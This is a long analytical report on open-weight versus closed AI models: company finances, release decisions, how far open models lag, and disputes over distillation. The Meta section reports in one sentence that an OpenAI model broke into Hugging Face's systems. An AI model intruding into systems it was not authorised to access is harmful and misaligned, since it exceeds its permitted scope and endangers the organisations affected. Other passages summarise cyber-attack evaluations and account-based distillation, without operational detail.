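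The survey is limited as evidence about income because it counted developers rather than tokens or dollars, so a student's experiment could count as much as a bank's main customer service system. The shares for "open only", "both" and "closed only" add up to 100 per cent, so the figures leave out developers who use neither. Mozilla also campaigns for open AI, though that makes its finding about production more believable, because the finding is unfavourable to open models.

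### Do the losses come from openness?

Zhipu probably loses some sales by releasing its models openly, but that alone is unlikely to explain its loss. At its API's gross margin of 24.6 per cent, Zhipu would have needed about RMB 8 billion in extra sales to cover its adjusted loss for the first half of 2026, nearly ten times its actual API revenue. To account for that many lost sales, other companies hosting Zhipu's models would need to have captured more than 90 per cent of the market for them.

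This calculation uses Zhipu's actual prices, but a closed developer might have charged more. If Zhipu had doubled its API prices without losing any customers, it would have earned another RMB 825 million, less than half of its adjusted loss. Openness and low prices together could account for much more of the loss than either does alone. But a closed Zhipu might have had far fewer customers.

Price wars made it much harder for model companies to make money in 2024. That May, DeepSeek released its V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens, a fifth to a tenth of the usual price. Within days, Alibaba cut the price of a Qwen model from $1.10 to $0.07, and ByteDance offered one of its own for $0.04. By January 2025, average prices in China had fallen by 92 per cent, according to China Innovation Watch. Zhipu's API margin fell from 3.4 per cent in 2024 to just below zero in the first half of 2025.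 ByteDance joined the price war with a closed model, but open weights made it harder to end, because any host could keep selling a published model cheaply after its developer raised the price.

Pressure on prices eased in 2026. Zhipu's average price doubled, and on 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices to 2.3–4.6 times their previous level. Zhipu's adjusted loss for the first half of the year still grew. Competition could easily push prices down again. In September, Moonshot released a preview of K2.8, which DoNews describes as nearly as capable as K3 at half the price. But low prices cannot be the main reason for Zhipu's recent losses, since its research spending alone was more than twice its revenue.

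Being young explains part of the difference between these companies and Anthropic, but how quickly a company finds customers who will pay high prices matters more than its age. Zhipu had a tiny API business in early 2025, and its losses are shrinking relative to its sales. MiniMax's adjusted loss also fell, from about 456 per cent of revenue to 251 per cent in a year. But Anthropic was founded in 2021, the same year as MiniMax and two years after Zhipu.

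Research spending is the most convincing common cause of the losses. Even if inference had cost nothing, Zhipu and MiniMax would both have lost money, because each spent more than twice its revenue on research. OpenAI and Anthropic spend much more on research, but their revenue covers a far greater share of it. It is harder to say why the closed companies earn so much more. Being closed lets them keep all the sales of their best models, but they also have easier access to chips and rich American customers, and their most capable models have usually been better.

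For now, investors pay for most of the research at Zhipu and MiniMax. By the end of June, Zhipu had spent over 93 per cent of the HK$4.9 billion it raised in its January listing. In July, it sold another HK$31.4 billion of shares, about $4 billion, which would cover roughly six years of research at its early 2026 rate of spending. MiniMax raised about $2 billion the same month, enough for more than three years. Neither company has to make a profit soon, but both would run out of money much faster if they tried to match OpenAI's research spending.

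## Why do companies open their models, close them, and open them again?

A company's accounts rarely explain why it decided to publish a model's weights, but its changes of policy are more informative. If a company praises openness for years and then closes its best model, something other than its principles may have changed. Its models may have fallen behind or caught up, it may have found something new to sell, or it may have come to think the technology was more dangerous.

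One popular explanation is that companies open their models when they are behind and close them when they lead. A company that is behind has few sales to lose, as Lerner and Tirole argued about ordinary software, while the leader can charge for something nobody else has. Meta is a good test of this explanation because it has both closed and reopened its models since 2025.

### Meta and Llama

Meta released its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023. Llama 2 followed in July under a licence that let most companies use it commercially. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users, nearly all of them Meta's largest rivals, had to ask Meta for permission.

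Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained why Meta releases its models openly in a July 2024 essay published with Llama 3.1. He wanted Meta to always have good AI for its products without depending on a competitor. Apple had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want the owner of a closed model to do the same. If many companies used Llama, they would also write tools and find savings that Meta could use.

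Zuckerberg also wrote in the essay that giving Llama away "doesn't undercut" Meta's revenue, because Meta did not rely on selling access to models for its income, as Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing* (2024) noted. He added that because AI was so competitive, publishing any one model would not give away much advantage over the next best model.

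This account fits Meta's position at the time. Meta earned nearly all its money from advertising, and OpenAI had the better-known and usually stronger models. Meta also had a motive that Zuckerberg did not stress. According to Time, free Llama models put Meta's competitors under financial pressure. With its advertising income, Meta could afford low AI prices much better than companies that sold AI.

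### The closed Muse Spark

Llama 4 was poorly received when it came out in April 2025, and a Meta executive denied that the company had trained it on the questions used to test it. Meta then spent heavily on a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*. He cited the risk from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

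The new group's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 without public weights. It powered Meta's assistant, and Meta gave API access only to selected partners, so Fortune (2026) considered it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would later include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

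Meta was a follower when it closed its best model, Muse Spark, which is the opposite of what the rule predicts. The Next Web (2026) suggested that Meta wanted to keep the model's design to itself while it tried to catch up. That is plausible, because a company that has just rebuilt its research group may have ideas its rivals lack even if its models are still worse.

Safety could also have been a reason. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) judged the risks acceptable for release in Meta's own assistant, where the company could add further safeguards. Someone who downloads the weights can remove those safeguards, so this judgement did not cover an open release.

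Meta's business was also changing. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) describes a turn towards proprietary models that the company could charge for. By the summer, Meta was offering Muse Spark to developers through its own API, and Zuckerberg was promoting it as strong AI "at very low cost". His 2024 argument for giving models away was weaker once Meta sold access to them.

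### Meta opens a model again

On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, and Meta released the weights of a small model called Muse Glimmer, its first open release in more than a year. Zuckerberg also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (Nolan, 2026) described Muse Spark 1.2 as the company's most advanced model on the market.

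Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. Meta's engineers got it under 20 gigabytes by storing each weight in four bits, so it could run on a personal computer with one graphics card. Meta trained it on data produced by the closed Muse Spark models. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that it beat two open models of similar size on half of about two dozen tests. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) calls its licence "permissive". Meta gave up little by releasing it, since customers who wanted the best performance would not have chosen so small a model.

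The promise about Muse Spark 1.2 was a better test, and Meta kept it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release on 15 October, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the renamed model as version 1.2. Meta had given this version extra safety training because outsiders would run it without Meta's filters. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that this training lowered the model's score by one point on a widely used index of ability. If safety was the main reason for withholding Muse Spark in April, the extra training solved the problem with little loss of ability.

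By October, however, version 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model, because Meta had released version 1.3 and the closed Muse Wonder. Lambert places Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and level with the main models from OpenAI and Google. The older model that Meta published, Muse Spark Open, was weaker than the best Chinese open models at programming, though Meta's own tests put it ahead of them at choosing and using software tools.

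The licence for Muse Spark Open is also stricter than Zuckerberg's essay might suggest. It bans military uses and requires products to display the model's name. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Lambert gives the limit as $20 million a month. Riley says the terms closely resemble Moonshot's for Kimi K3. Lambert adds that the conditions extend to the model's outputs, so developers can't be sure whether they may train other models on those outputs. Zuckerberg's essay, however, defended learning from anything one can observe.

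Patience judged that Meta made no money directly from the model, but Meta can make money through a separate agreement with each large host. In 2024, Meta could plausibly claim that it had no model business to protect. Two years later, it had an API, a closed flagship model and a licence that restricted resale.

### Zuckerberg's argument about power

Zuckerberg's own explanation for openness is mainly political. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he asks who will have access to superintelligence and what they will use it for. He rejects control by a few trustworthy experts because, he says, concentrated power has not led to safe outcomes in the past. He also argues that there is no single correct way to live, so each person should be able to direct AI for their own purposes. In a passage quoted by ABC News, he warns that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, which would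 shift power from individuals to institutions.

This resembles Hibbard's argument from 2008, and the fact that Meta benefits from it does not make it wrong. Open weights do limit what an AI company can control. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) gives an example from that summer. After an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself. Closed models had restrictions on cybersecurity work, so if every capable model had been closed, Hugging Face would have needed a supplier's permission in the middle of an attack.

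Most of the essay's concrete promises do not involve open weights, though. Zuckerberg offers billions of people a personal agent, with a free version and an auction for those who want more computing power. Meta would run these services, so it would still decide which model people used and what that model refused to do. He also proposes a mode in which "even Meta" could not see the user's information, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). That would protect privacy, but it would not let people change the model or keep using it after Meta withdrew it.

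Publishing weights spreads control more widely, within limits. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, which take up 816 gigabytes even at one byte each. Meta showed it running on two linked Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. A small business could buy those machines, but most people would still depend on a hosting company. They could choose among several, since seven companies offered the model on the day of its release.

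But critics of Llama warned in 2024 that open models had already contributed to harms such as deepfakes and that stronger models could cause much worse ones. Zuckerberg conceded part of this in July 2025 when he used the word "careful". His August essay responded by giving Meta's independent board the job of approving the safety criteria for releases, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg's Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*. If those criteria get harder to meet as models improve, Meta would withhold the systems that make his worry about concentrated power most serious.

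The political argument does not fully explain Meta's behaviour. Zuckerberg made it in 2024 and again in 2026, but Meta closed its best model in between. The argument may still help explain why Meta returned to open releases at all. Meta said in April that it hoped to open later versions of Muse Spark, and it did so within about six months.

### Alibaba

Alibaba, the Chinese shopping and cloud company, has published Qwen models since 2023, but it has often kept the largest ones closed. In April 2025 it released the whole Qwen3 family, including the 235-billion-parameter flagship, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. At a conference that September, it introduced a larger model, Qwen3-Max, which it offered only through its own services. At the same conference, chief executive Eddie Wu said Alibaba wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era.

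The comparison fits because Google gives away the core of Android and makes money from the services people use on it. Alibaba's version was open core, with Qwen3-Max as the paid flagship. Alibaba was behind the leading American companies in September 2025, so under the rule it should have opened Qwen3-Max. But unlike a small laboratory, it could sell a closed model to its existing cloud customers.

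By August 2026, Alibaba had opened a model from its Max line, Qwen3.8-Max, which Reuters listed among the leading open-weight models. Competition may have contributed, because customers who could get Kimi K3 from many hosts had less reason to accept a model tied to one cloud. Alibaba's newer licences restrict large commercial users, however, so it has not returned to its 2025 terms.

### Mistral

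Mistral became known in 2023 by publishing small, efficient models under the Apache licence. In February 2024 it released its most capable model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights, and sold access through its own service and Microsoft's cloud. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, said sales would help pay for expensive research and Mistral would keep offering open models.

Unlike Zuckerberg, Mensch gave a plainly financial reason, which fits Mistral's position. The company was less than a year old, had no advertising or cloud business to support it, and was behind OpenAI's GPT-4 by its own tests. This is the clearest case of a follower closing its best model. Mistral thought the model was good enough to sell, and Microsoft could bring it customers.

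Mistral has since moved back and forth between restricting its models and opening them. In July 2024 it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research, but companies had to pay for commercial use. It kept Mistral Medium 3 closed in May 2025, then released Mistral Large 3 under the Apache licence that December. When Lambert wrote in mid-October 2026, Mistral had announced Mistral Large 4 but not yet released its weights.

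The release of Large 3 fits the rule, since Mistral had fallen further behind the largest American companies by then. But either of two other reasons might also have been enough. Mistral had raised €1.7 billion three months before the release, so it had less need for immediate sales. Many of its European customers also want to run models on their own machines, and Mistral can charge for helping them.

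### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI was a leading AI developer when it released two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It released both under the Apache licence, and in its own tests the larger one came close to o4-mini, a smaller model it sold through its API. Altman had said in January, shortly after DeepSeek released its open R1 model, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that openness was not the company's highest priority. At the launch, OpenAI talked about making AI widely available and giving developers an American alternative built on democratic values.

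Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, a closed model. Some customers could now replace a paid OpenAI model with gpt-oss, but they could already have switched to free models from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Releasing gpt-oss could keep some of these customers using OpenAI's tools and formats. It might also help OpenAI reach organisations that could not send their data to an outside company. Google similarly keeps its Gemini models closed and releases smaller open models called Gemma.

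These releases suggest that the rule applies to individual models rather than whole companies. A leader can publish a model that is well behind the frontier without giving up its lead, so whether it releases any models is less informative than which ones it keeps closed at the time.

### Nvidia and Amazon

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, publishes a family of models called Nemotron, which it presents as transparent and efficient models that developers can build on. In Meta's tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 27.2 on a set of professional tasks, far below Muse Spark Open's 61.8, so Nvidia looks like another follower. But Nvidia would have good reason to publish Nemotron even if the model were excellent, because whoever runs or retrains it needs chips.

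This also explains why Nvidia can be more open than Meta. It has released Nemotron's weights, much of its training data and many of its methods. Releasing that much would help a model seller's competitors, but Nvidia sells chips, so a competitor that learns to train a model is also a customer. Open models benefit rival chip makers too. Meta released Muse Spark Open with versions for AMD, Apple and Intel chips as well as Nvidia's.

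Amazon, which rents out cloud computing, has its own open-weight model, Ergo. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranked Ergo the best American open-weight model on 3 December, so Meta had held that position for no more than seven weeks. Amazon also sells access to models from Anthropic, in which it is a major investor, and to Kimi K3, for which it shares revenue with Moonshot. If customers chose Ergo instead, Amazon could keep the developer's share of the revenue. Amazon could also do this with a closed model, which rival clouds could not host. Whether it should open Ergo therefore depends on whether free weights attract enough extra customers to its cloud.

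### Do followers open and leaders close?

The table applies the rule to the main decisions. "Leader" means a company whose best model is among the most capable in the world, open or closed.

| Decision | Position at the time | Main business | Does it fit the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta opens Llama, 2023–24 | Follower | Advertising | Yes |
| Mistral withholds Mistral Large, February 2024 | Follower | Selling models | No |
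| OpenAI opens gpt-oss, August 2025 | Leader | Selling models | Only in that it kept its best models closed |
| Alibaba withholds Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | Follower | Shopping and cloud | No |
| Mistral opens Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | Follower | Selling models and related services | Yes |
| Meta withholds Muse Spark, April 2026 | Follower | Advertising | No |
| Alibaba opens Qwen3.8-Max, 2026 | Follower, but close | Shopping and cloud | Yes |
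| Meta withholds Muse Wonder, October 2026 | Close to the leaders | Advertising | Yes |
| Nvidia opens Nemotron 3 | Follower | Chips | Yes, but its chip business is a better explanation |
| Amazon opens Ergo, 2026 | Follower | Shopping and cloud | Yes, though its cloud business may matter more |

None of these companies published the most capable model in the world, which is consistent with "leaders close". But "followers open" has three exceptions in the table, and Anthropic is a fourth. It was behind OpenAI when it began selling Claude in 2023, but it did not publish Claude's weights.

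The followers that closed their models had other ways to reach users. Mistral had Microsoft, Alibaba had its cloud and Meta had its apps. Moonshot had nothing comparable when its first closed model did badly, and it opened the next ones. Access to customers therefore seems to matter as well as quality. But access can't be the whole explanation either, because Alibaba and Meta later published strong models while they still had the same cloud and apps.

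The rule is also easy to defend by changing the definition of "leader". In October 2026, Meta's open models led other American ones but trailed Chinese ones, and its closed model was close to the top. Whether Meta counted as a leader therefore depended on the comparison. A fair test would have to choose the comparison in advance, and ten decisions by six companies are too few to settle much.

Closing models may be partly a cause of a company's lead as well as a result of it, because a company that charges for its best model can spend the income on a better one. OpenAI began charging for GPT-3 in 2020, before it had a large business to protect. To separate the two explanations, we would need to see whether a leader that published its best model kept its position, but none of these companies has done this.

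A company that built AGI first would be in that position. When Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that publishing one model gives little away, he was assuming that competitors had something nearly as good. If they did not, the developer would give up far more by releasing its model than Meta did by releasing Llama. The concentration of power that he warns about would therefore be greatest when his company, or any other, had the most to gain from keeping the weights.

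## Can open models keep up with the frontier?

The best closed models have been ahead of the best open-weight ones since at least 2023, usually by a few months. An open developer that is a few weeks behind can compete for almost any customer, but one that is two years behind can sell only to people with easy tasks or little money. Recent estimates of the lag range from about two to ten months, partly because methods differ and partly because open models are much closer on some tasks than others.

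### Measuring the lag

A chart of test scores over time can show how far open models trail closed ones. One line follows the best closed model available to the public on each date, and another follows the best open-weight model. Both lines rise in steps, because the best score changes only when somebody releases a better model. The vertical distance between them is the gap in points. The horizontal distance from today's point on the open line back to the closed line is the lag, which is the number of days since the closed line first reached or passed that score.

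*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on 3 December 2026, using the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from results on tests of differing difficulty. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude model, Fable 5.1, had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days before, so the lag was about three months. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days earlier, so Ergo was about six months behind.

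The size of the lag depends heavily on when it is measured. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was only 64 days behind. The lag then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open model. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, so 12 of the 64 days came from its decision to sell access before publishing the weights.

Raschka's figures for earlier models, all measured on the day the weights came out, show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a straight line to the lags on one benchmark and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days for that date. Doubleword didn't take the forecast very seriously and warned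 that a single benchmark gives an incomplete picture.

The research group Epoch AI measures how far open models trail closed ones using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the gap averaged 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had previously found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

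Epoch counts an open model as having caught up once the closed one is "not significantly better", meaning that the open model beats it in at least 5 per cent of recalculations using resampled test results. When Epoch instead required the open model's score to be higher outright, the average lag rose from four months to six. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. Going by those scores alone, K2.6 was at least six months behind by the end of May, but its true level could have been anywhere from about 148 to 159.

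Mozilla fitted growth curves to results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model could (2^(4.4/5.5)). Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of about 12 hours, which implies about 7 hours for the best open model at the same date.

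In Mozilla's fit, open models were also improving faster, with task lengths doubling every 3.9 months. At those rates, they would catch up in about 11 months. As with Doubleword's forecast, a small change in either rate would change that date substantially.

### Different tasks, different lags

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open model at such work, was six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Anthropic's researchers found a slightly shorter gap for one demanding skill, building complete software attacks without help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 was strong at this about five months after Anthropic announced the first model that could do it.

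Earlier in the year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, the open GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The institute also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The institute treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether the model lacked a particular security skill or lost track of a long task.

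How far DeepSeek's V4 Pro trails closed models depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks scores on Artificial Analysis' general index, puts it 2.2 months behind the first closed model to reach its level. The institute placed it five months behind on short security tasks. In the simulated attack, V4 Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not the best of its time.

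Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers who know what a test looks like can train a model on similar problems, which may raise its score more than its general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and suggests the same explanation. Closed developers can tune their models to public tests too, so the difference between the two lags is more informative than either lag alone.

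Some of the largest differences between open and closed models are in ordinary office work. In Mozilla's comparison, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional tasks graded by experts, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 41 per cent. That difference would matter more to a law firm with thousands of pages of contracts than a few points on a general index. But K3 ranked first among all models at building websites when it came out, and it was nearly level with OpenAI's best model at carrying out tasks through typed computer commands. Developers ran most of these tests themselves, so small differences don't mean much.

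### Models that closed labs hold back

All these comparisons leave out models that outsiders cannot test. Raschka notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch warns that such models make its estimate too low.

The true lag is the public lag plus how long the leader withheld its model from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so it does not appear on a chart of public models. If Mythos Preview could already match Ergo's score of 323 that month, Ergo was seven or eight months behind in December, rather than six. Closed labs may have withheld other models for more or less time, and outsiders can't reliably estimate the average.

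Open developers have unreleased models too, but a company that depends on new releases to attract users and investors has a strong reason to publish quickly, as Moonshot did. A closed lab with a successful product can wait and use an unreleased model for its own research in the meantime, so it may benefit from its lead before anyone outside knows about it.

### Could a follower take the lead?

A follower needs much less computing power to reach a given level of capability than the first developer did. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 on Epoch's index. GPT-5 scored 150.0 and took about 11 times as much computing to train, though Epoch calls that estimate speculative. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, took less than half the computing that OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4 three years earlier. Training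 methods have improved a great deal since then, and a follower can see which approaches have worked for others.

Taking the lead would be more expensive, because a developer at the frontier has to try many ideas at large scale without knowing which will succeed. The estimates above leave out the cost of those experiments. Chinese developers, who make most of the best open models, have to split a limited supply of chips between research and customers, and they have much less revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-term contest is therefore more about economics than ability. He also thinks closed labs could gain a clear technical advantage, possibly by training their models directly on user feedback. An open developer would find this harder if most people used its model through other hosts.

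Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* predicted that during 2026 closed models would leap ahead in directions open ones were unlikely to follow. The lags measured later in the year don't show such a leap, though they would miss one in private models. When Moonshot released K3 in July, Lambert thought the gap had narrowed from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Interconnects credited Moonshot with scaling up known methods well. With DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, DeepSeek was faster than many American companies to develop a model that reasons at length before answering. A follower can therefore get ahead of some leaders when methods change, but no open developer has yet held first place across general tests.

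### Learning from closed models

A developer can save time and money through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, as Meta did when it made the small Muse Glimmer from its closed Muse Spark models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It argued that the companies' rapid progress depended in significant part on abilities taken from American models. Fortune (2026) noted that the line between theft and normal industry practice is blurred.

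American officials went further. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. In September a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of companies accused of distillation. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy for developing AI, and said it greatly reduced the time and money the companies needed.

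Moonshot denied that K3 was a copy. In an interview, Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, attributed the improvement to original design work, including a training method that he said halved the cost of reaching a given performance (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Another employee, Randy Xia, joked that Moonshot must have set a world record if it had distilled, trained and released K3 in the 15 days after Fable came out (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Xia dated Fable's release to 1 July, but Raschka's count puts it on 9 June, more than five weeks before K3, which is still very little time to develop a model of that size. However, the timing is no defence against the accusation from February, which concerned earlier versions of Claude.

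China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims baseless and accused the United States of a double standard, saying that American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation with a short commentary, points out that the ministry rejected the accusation while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both can be true only if Chinese companies are an exception to the practice or distil models from outside the United States.

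*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers outside Moonshot also doubted the claim about K3, because they saw no evidence for it, and pointed to the model's technical innovations. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, criticised K3 for other reasons but accepted that distillation could not explain its performance. Ball's view carries some weight because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and would benefit if people thought K3 was a copy.

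Anthropic's evidence about the accounts is fairly specific, though the company sells competing models and supports limits on chip exports to China. A count of exchanges measures how much material a developer collected, not how much its model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) made a similar point about all the published figures. Distillation probably shortened the lag, but nobody outside the companies can say by how many weeks.

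A better test may be coming. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data taken from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. If the followers depend heavily on such data and cannot get it from other companies' models, the open models they train from now on should fall further behind. Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro only 11 days after the announcement, too soon to show much of any effect.

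Zuckerberg's defence of learning from anything one can observe is relevant to this dispute too. People do learn from competitors' products, and closed developers trained their own models on text that others wrote. But his principle does not settle whether a company may open false accounts and break a contract to observe something.

Distillation can bring an open developer's model close to a stronger one at low cost, but to overtake the stronger model, the developer needs its own research, data and computing. The more the developer relies on distillation, the more it depends on someone else to keep paying for work at the frontier.

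### How long can a closed lab earn from its lead?

Closed labs can charge high prices for work that no open model can do. Once an open model catches up, customers can buy that work from any company that hosts the model, and the price falls. Interconnects describes closed models as constantly making more valuable tasks possible, while open models make known tasks much cheaper. If open models consistently trail by a few months, a closed lab would have that long to earn back the cost of each advance.

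Suppose, using invented figures, that a closed lab spends $2 billion to develop a model that it sells for a year. It makes a gross profit of $500 million a month until an open model catches up, and $100 million a month afterwards. The open model's developer spends $300 million to reach the same level, then makes a gross profit of $40 million a month until the year ends.

| Lag | Closed lab's result | Open developer's result |
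|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Breaks even | $100m profit |
| 4 months | $800m profit | $20m profit |
| 8 months | $2,400m profit | $140m loss |

A longer lag lets the closed lab pay for a larger next model but gives the open developer less time to earn money before customers move on. A shorter lag helps the open developer only while the closed lab keeps investing. If the lag disappeared, the closed lab would lose $800 million and might well cut its research. If it did, the open developer could no longer follow the closed lab's results and would have to fund a $2 billion project itself, with a gross profit of only $480 million a year.

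Dean Ball, arguing the closed labs' side, complained that open-weight models reduce the commercial return on frontier models. His employer has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but he describes a real effect.

Closed models also shorten the window. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it on Epoch's index after 103 days, and OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 soon afterwards. Moonshot's open model K2.5 still scored slightly below GPT-5 in January 2026, and K2.6 passed it only in April. GPT-5 seems to have earned too little to cover its research, but on these scores its lead had ended months before Moonshot caught up. Customers may still have moved some of their easier work to cheaper open models.

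A closed lab can regain its lead by releasing a better model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 84 days after Fable 5, so by the time an open developer matches one Claude model, customers may already be paying for the next. This protects the lab's prices as long as it can keep improving its models, which requires continued heavy spending on research.

The window also matters less for work that does not need the best model. One investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' requests, leaving the rest to OpenAI and Anthropic. If those requests are valuable enough, they could still pay for frontier research. But if customers decide that a model from six months ago is good enough for nearly everything, a closed lab could keep its technical lead and still lose most of the income that funds its research.

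## Does openness speed up progress towards AGI?

When a developer publishes its work, other researchers can use it without repeating it, check it for mistakes and extend it, which should speed up the field. But competitors can also copy it, which leaves the developer with less money and less reason to pay for the next advance.

In *My opinion about open source AI*, Marek Rosa (2024), who founded the AI company GoodAI, suggests that if GPT-4 had been open, it would already have led to many new services and perhaps to an open GPT-4.5. But he points out that Google could afford AI research and the purchase of DeepMind because it had kept its search engine proprietary.

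### What a developer can share

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), treats openness as several separate choices. A developer can share its source code, scientific ideas, data or safety techniques. It can also be open about what its systems can do, what it expects them to do next, and its own goals and governance. For example, a laboratory could publish its safety methods but keep its training code secret. When Bostrom uses "openness" without qualification, he means releasing code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

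His list does not include model weights, so his analysis applies more directly to a paper that explains a new training method than to a downloadable model like Qwen or Kimi.

### The effect on speed

Bostrom expected openness to speed up progress in the short term. Any number of people can use an algorithm without using it up, so sharing existing work spreads the best current techniques at almost no cost. He thought the effect would be small because researchers already published so much.

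Over a period long enough for new research to reach products, the effect of openness depends on whether every developer has to share or a single laboratory chooses to. A law or custom that made every developer share would reduce the temporary monopoly profits that pay for research, but it would also save researchers from duplicating one another's work and negotiating over patents. Bostrom could not say which effect would be larger. He thought a single laboratory that chose to share more than is profitable would probably speed up progress, especially in theory and in methods of production, because its competitors' incentives would stay mostly intact. But in an economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul that Bostrom cites, free innovations can drive out so much commercial research that growth slows.

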